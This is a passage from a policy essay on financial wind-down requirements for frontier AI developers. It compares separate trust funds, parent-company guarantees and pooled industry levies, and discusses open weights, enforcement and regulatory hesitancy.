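Companies often warn that new rules will drive away investment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed a rival settlement in the Ohio case, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff* (2025) objected that the terms were discriminatory, rested on too little evidence and would discourage companies from investing in the state. The threat is more believable for AI than for coal, because an AI developer can serve customers from another country, while a coal mine can't move.

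For that reason, the duty should depend on where the users are, as duties under the EU's AI Act largely do. A developer that moved its headquarters to avoid a $6.9m annual cost would still have to pay it while serving American customers. A small country would have less leverage, since a developer might stop selling there. The fund should also be held in a trust in the users' country, because a foreign bankruptcy court may have little interest in keeping their service running.

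### Rich parent companies and industry levies

Google's users would probably gain little if its parent company, Alphabet, put $115m in a trust, because Alphabet could pay for a shutdown out of its ordinary cash. A rule that ignored this would waste money and make wind-down requirements look foolish.

A parent company's wealth helps only if the parent has to pay. A subsidiary can fail while its parent stays rich, and a large investor without control owes nothing. The rule could therefore accept a written guarantee from the top parent company. Ohio's exemption is a good model for the financial test because it requires both a strong credit rating and cash worth ten times the collateral. For a $115m fund, the parent would need more than $1.15bn in cash. The offshore proposal, by contrast, would accept a credit rating of BB-.

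The parent company would still have to write a plan, because having money doesn't ensure that users get notice. OpenAI had plenty of money when it withdrew GPT-4o without warning.

A pooled levy is the other main alternative to separate funds. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. Suppose there are eight, each needs $115m to close, and each pays $5m a year into a pool.

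| | Separate fund | Parent guarantee | Pooled levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to each developer | $6.9m in cash costs, or a surety's premium | Very little | $5m |
| One developer fails in the first year | $115m | $115m, if the parent can pay | $40m |
| One developer fails after three years | $115m | $115m, if the parent can pay | $115m, leaving $5m |
| Three fail together after three years | $345m | Depends on three parents | $120m |
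| Effect on the developer's care | Strong with a cash deposit, weaker with a surety | Gives the parent a reason to watch | Weak, unless riskier developers pay more |

In this example the levy costs nearly as much as a separate fund and provides much less, because the developer still owns the cash in a separate fund but doesn't get the levy back. A pool works better with many members, and there are few frontier developers. A pool could still pay for things that no single developer will cover, such as warnings about a downloaded model whose developer has closed.

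A parent company's guarantee is the best choice for a subsidiary with a financially very strong parent, but an independent start-up has no parent to provide one. The guarantee is less reliable in an industry-wide crash, because the parent's credit rating may fall just as the subsidiary fails. The rule can require the parent to replace its guarantee with cash after a downgrade, but a parent in trouble may not have the cash.

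### Open weights

A wind-down fund cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A strict rule could make the problem worse, because a developer facing a six-month wind-down might find it cheaper to publish the weights and tell customers to run the model themselves. This would be convenient for users with the right hardware, but it would remove the last chance to control a dangerous model.

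The rule should therefore state that publishing the weights doesn't end the duty, and that a developer that is shutting down may publish them only after a safety review. A developer whose model was open from the start would fund the shutdown of its own hosted service and a fixed period of support, perhaps two years of security warnings.

Downloaded copies of a model would remain out of reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models that spread well beyond the leading companies, and suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. That is a sensible use of public money, but it has little to do with winding down a company. A wind-down fund is mainly a tool for hosted services, and lawmakers should not present it as protection against downloaded models.

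### Paying for permission

In Marana, the one council member who voted against the new rules doubted that the town could enforce its noise limits against companies that might treat fines as a cost of doing business. Similarly, a developer that has deposited $115m in a wind-down fund may feel it has paid for the right to launch a risky model, and politicians may feel they have dealt with the problem.

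The law can prevent part of this by stating that the fund is neither a licence nor a limit on liability. Coal companies must follow the reclamation rules no matter how large their bonds are. The $115m in the example would cover closing the service and the first response to an incident, but no compensation, so a developer that caused $1bn of harm would still owe $1bn.

The political danger, that passing a fund could make stronger rules less likely, is harder to remove. A fund is easier to pass than a ban on dangerous training runs, and a government that has just overcome industry opposition to one law may not want to take on another. Supporters of stronger rules would have good reason to insist that the fund come with safety standards or after them.

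### Regulators who are afraid to act

A regulator could also hesitate to use its powers over a financially weak developer, as coal regulators did in West Virginia. AI adds a further danger, because customers can leave in days. If large customers learned that the trustee had started inspecting a developer's accounts, they might switch at once, and a company that could have survived would fail.

Automatic triggers and an independent trustee would take some of these decisions away from nervous officials, and money in a trust would make the remaining decisions less frightening. The first stage could stay confidential as long as it involved only inspecting accounts and preparing notices. Closing sign-ups would be public, so the trustee should wait to do that until the warning signs were clear.

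The hardest part would still be demanding more money. A year of growth could require an extra $60m, which a struggling developer might not have. The regulator could stop the developer from taking new customers until it paid, which would keep the shortfall from growing. But the developer may need new customers to survive, so some regulators will put off the demand.
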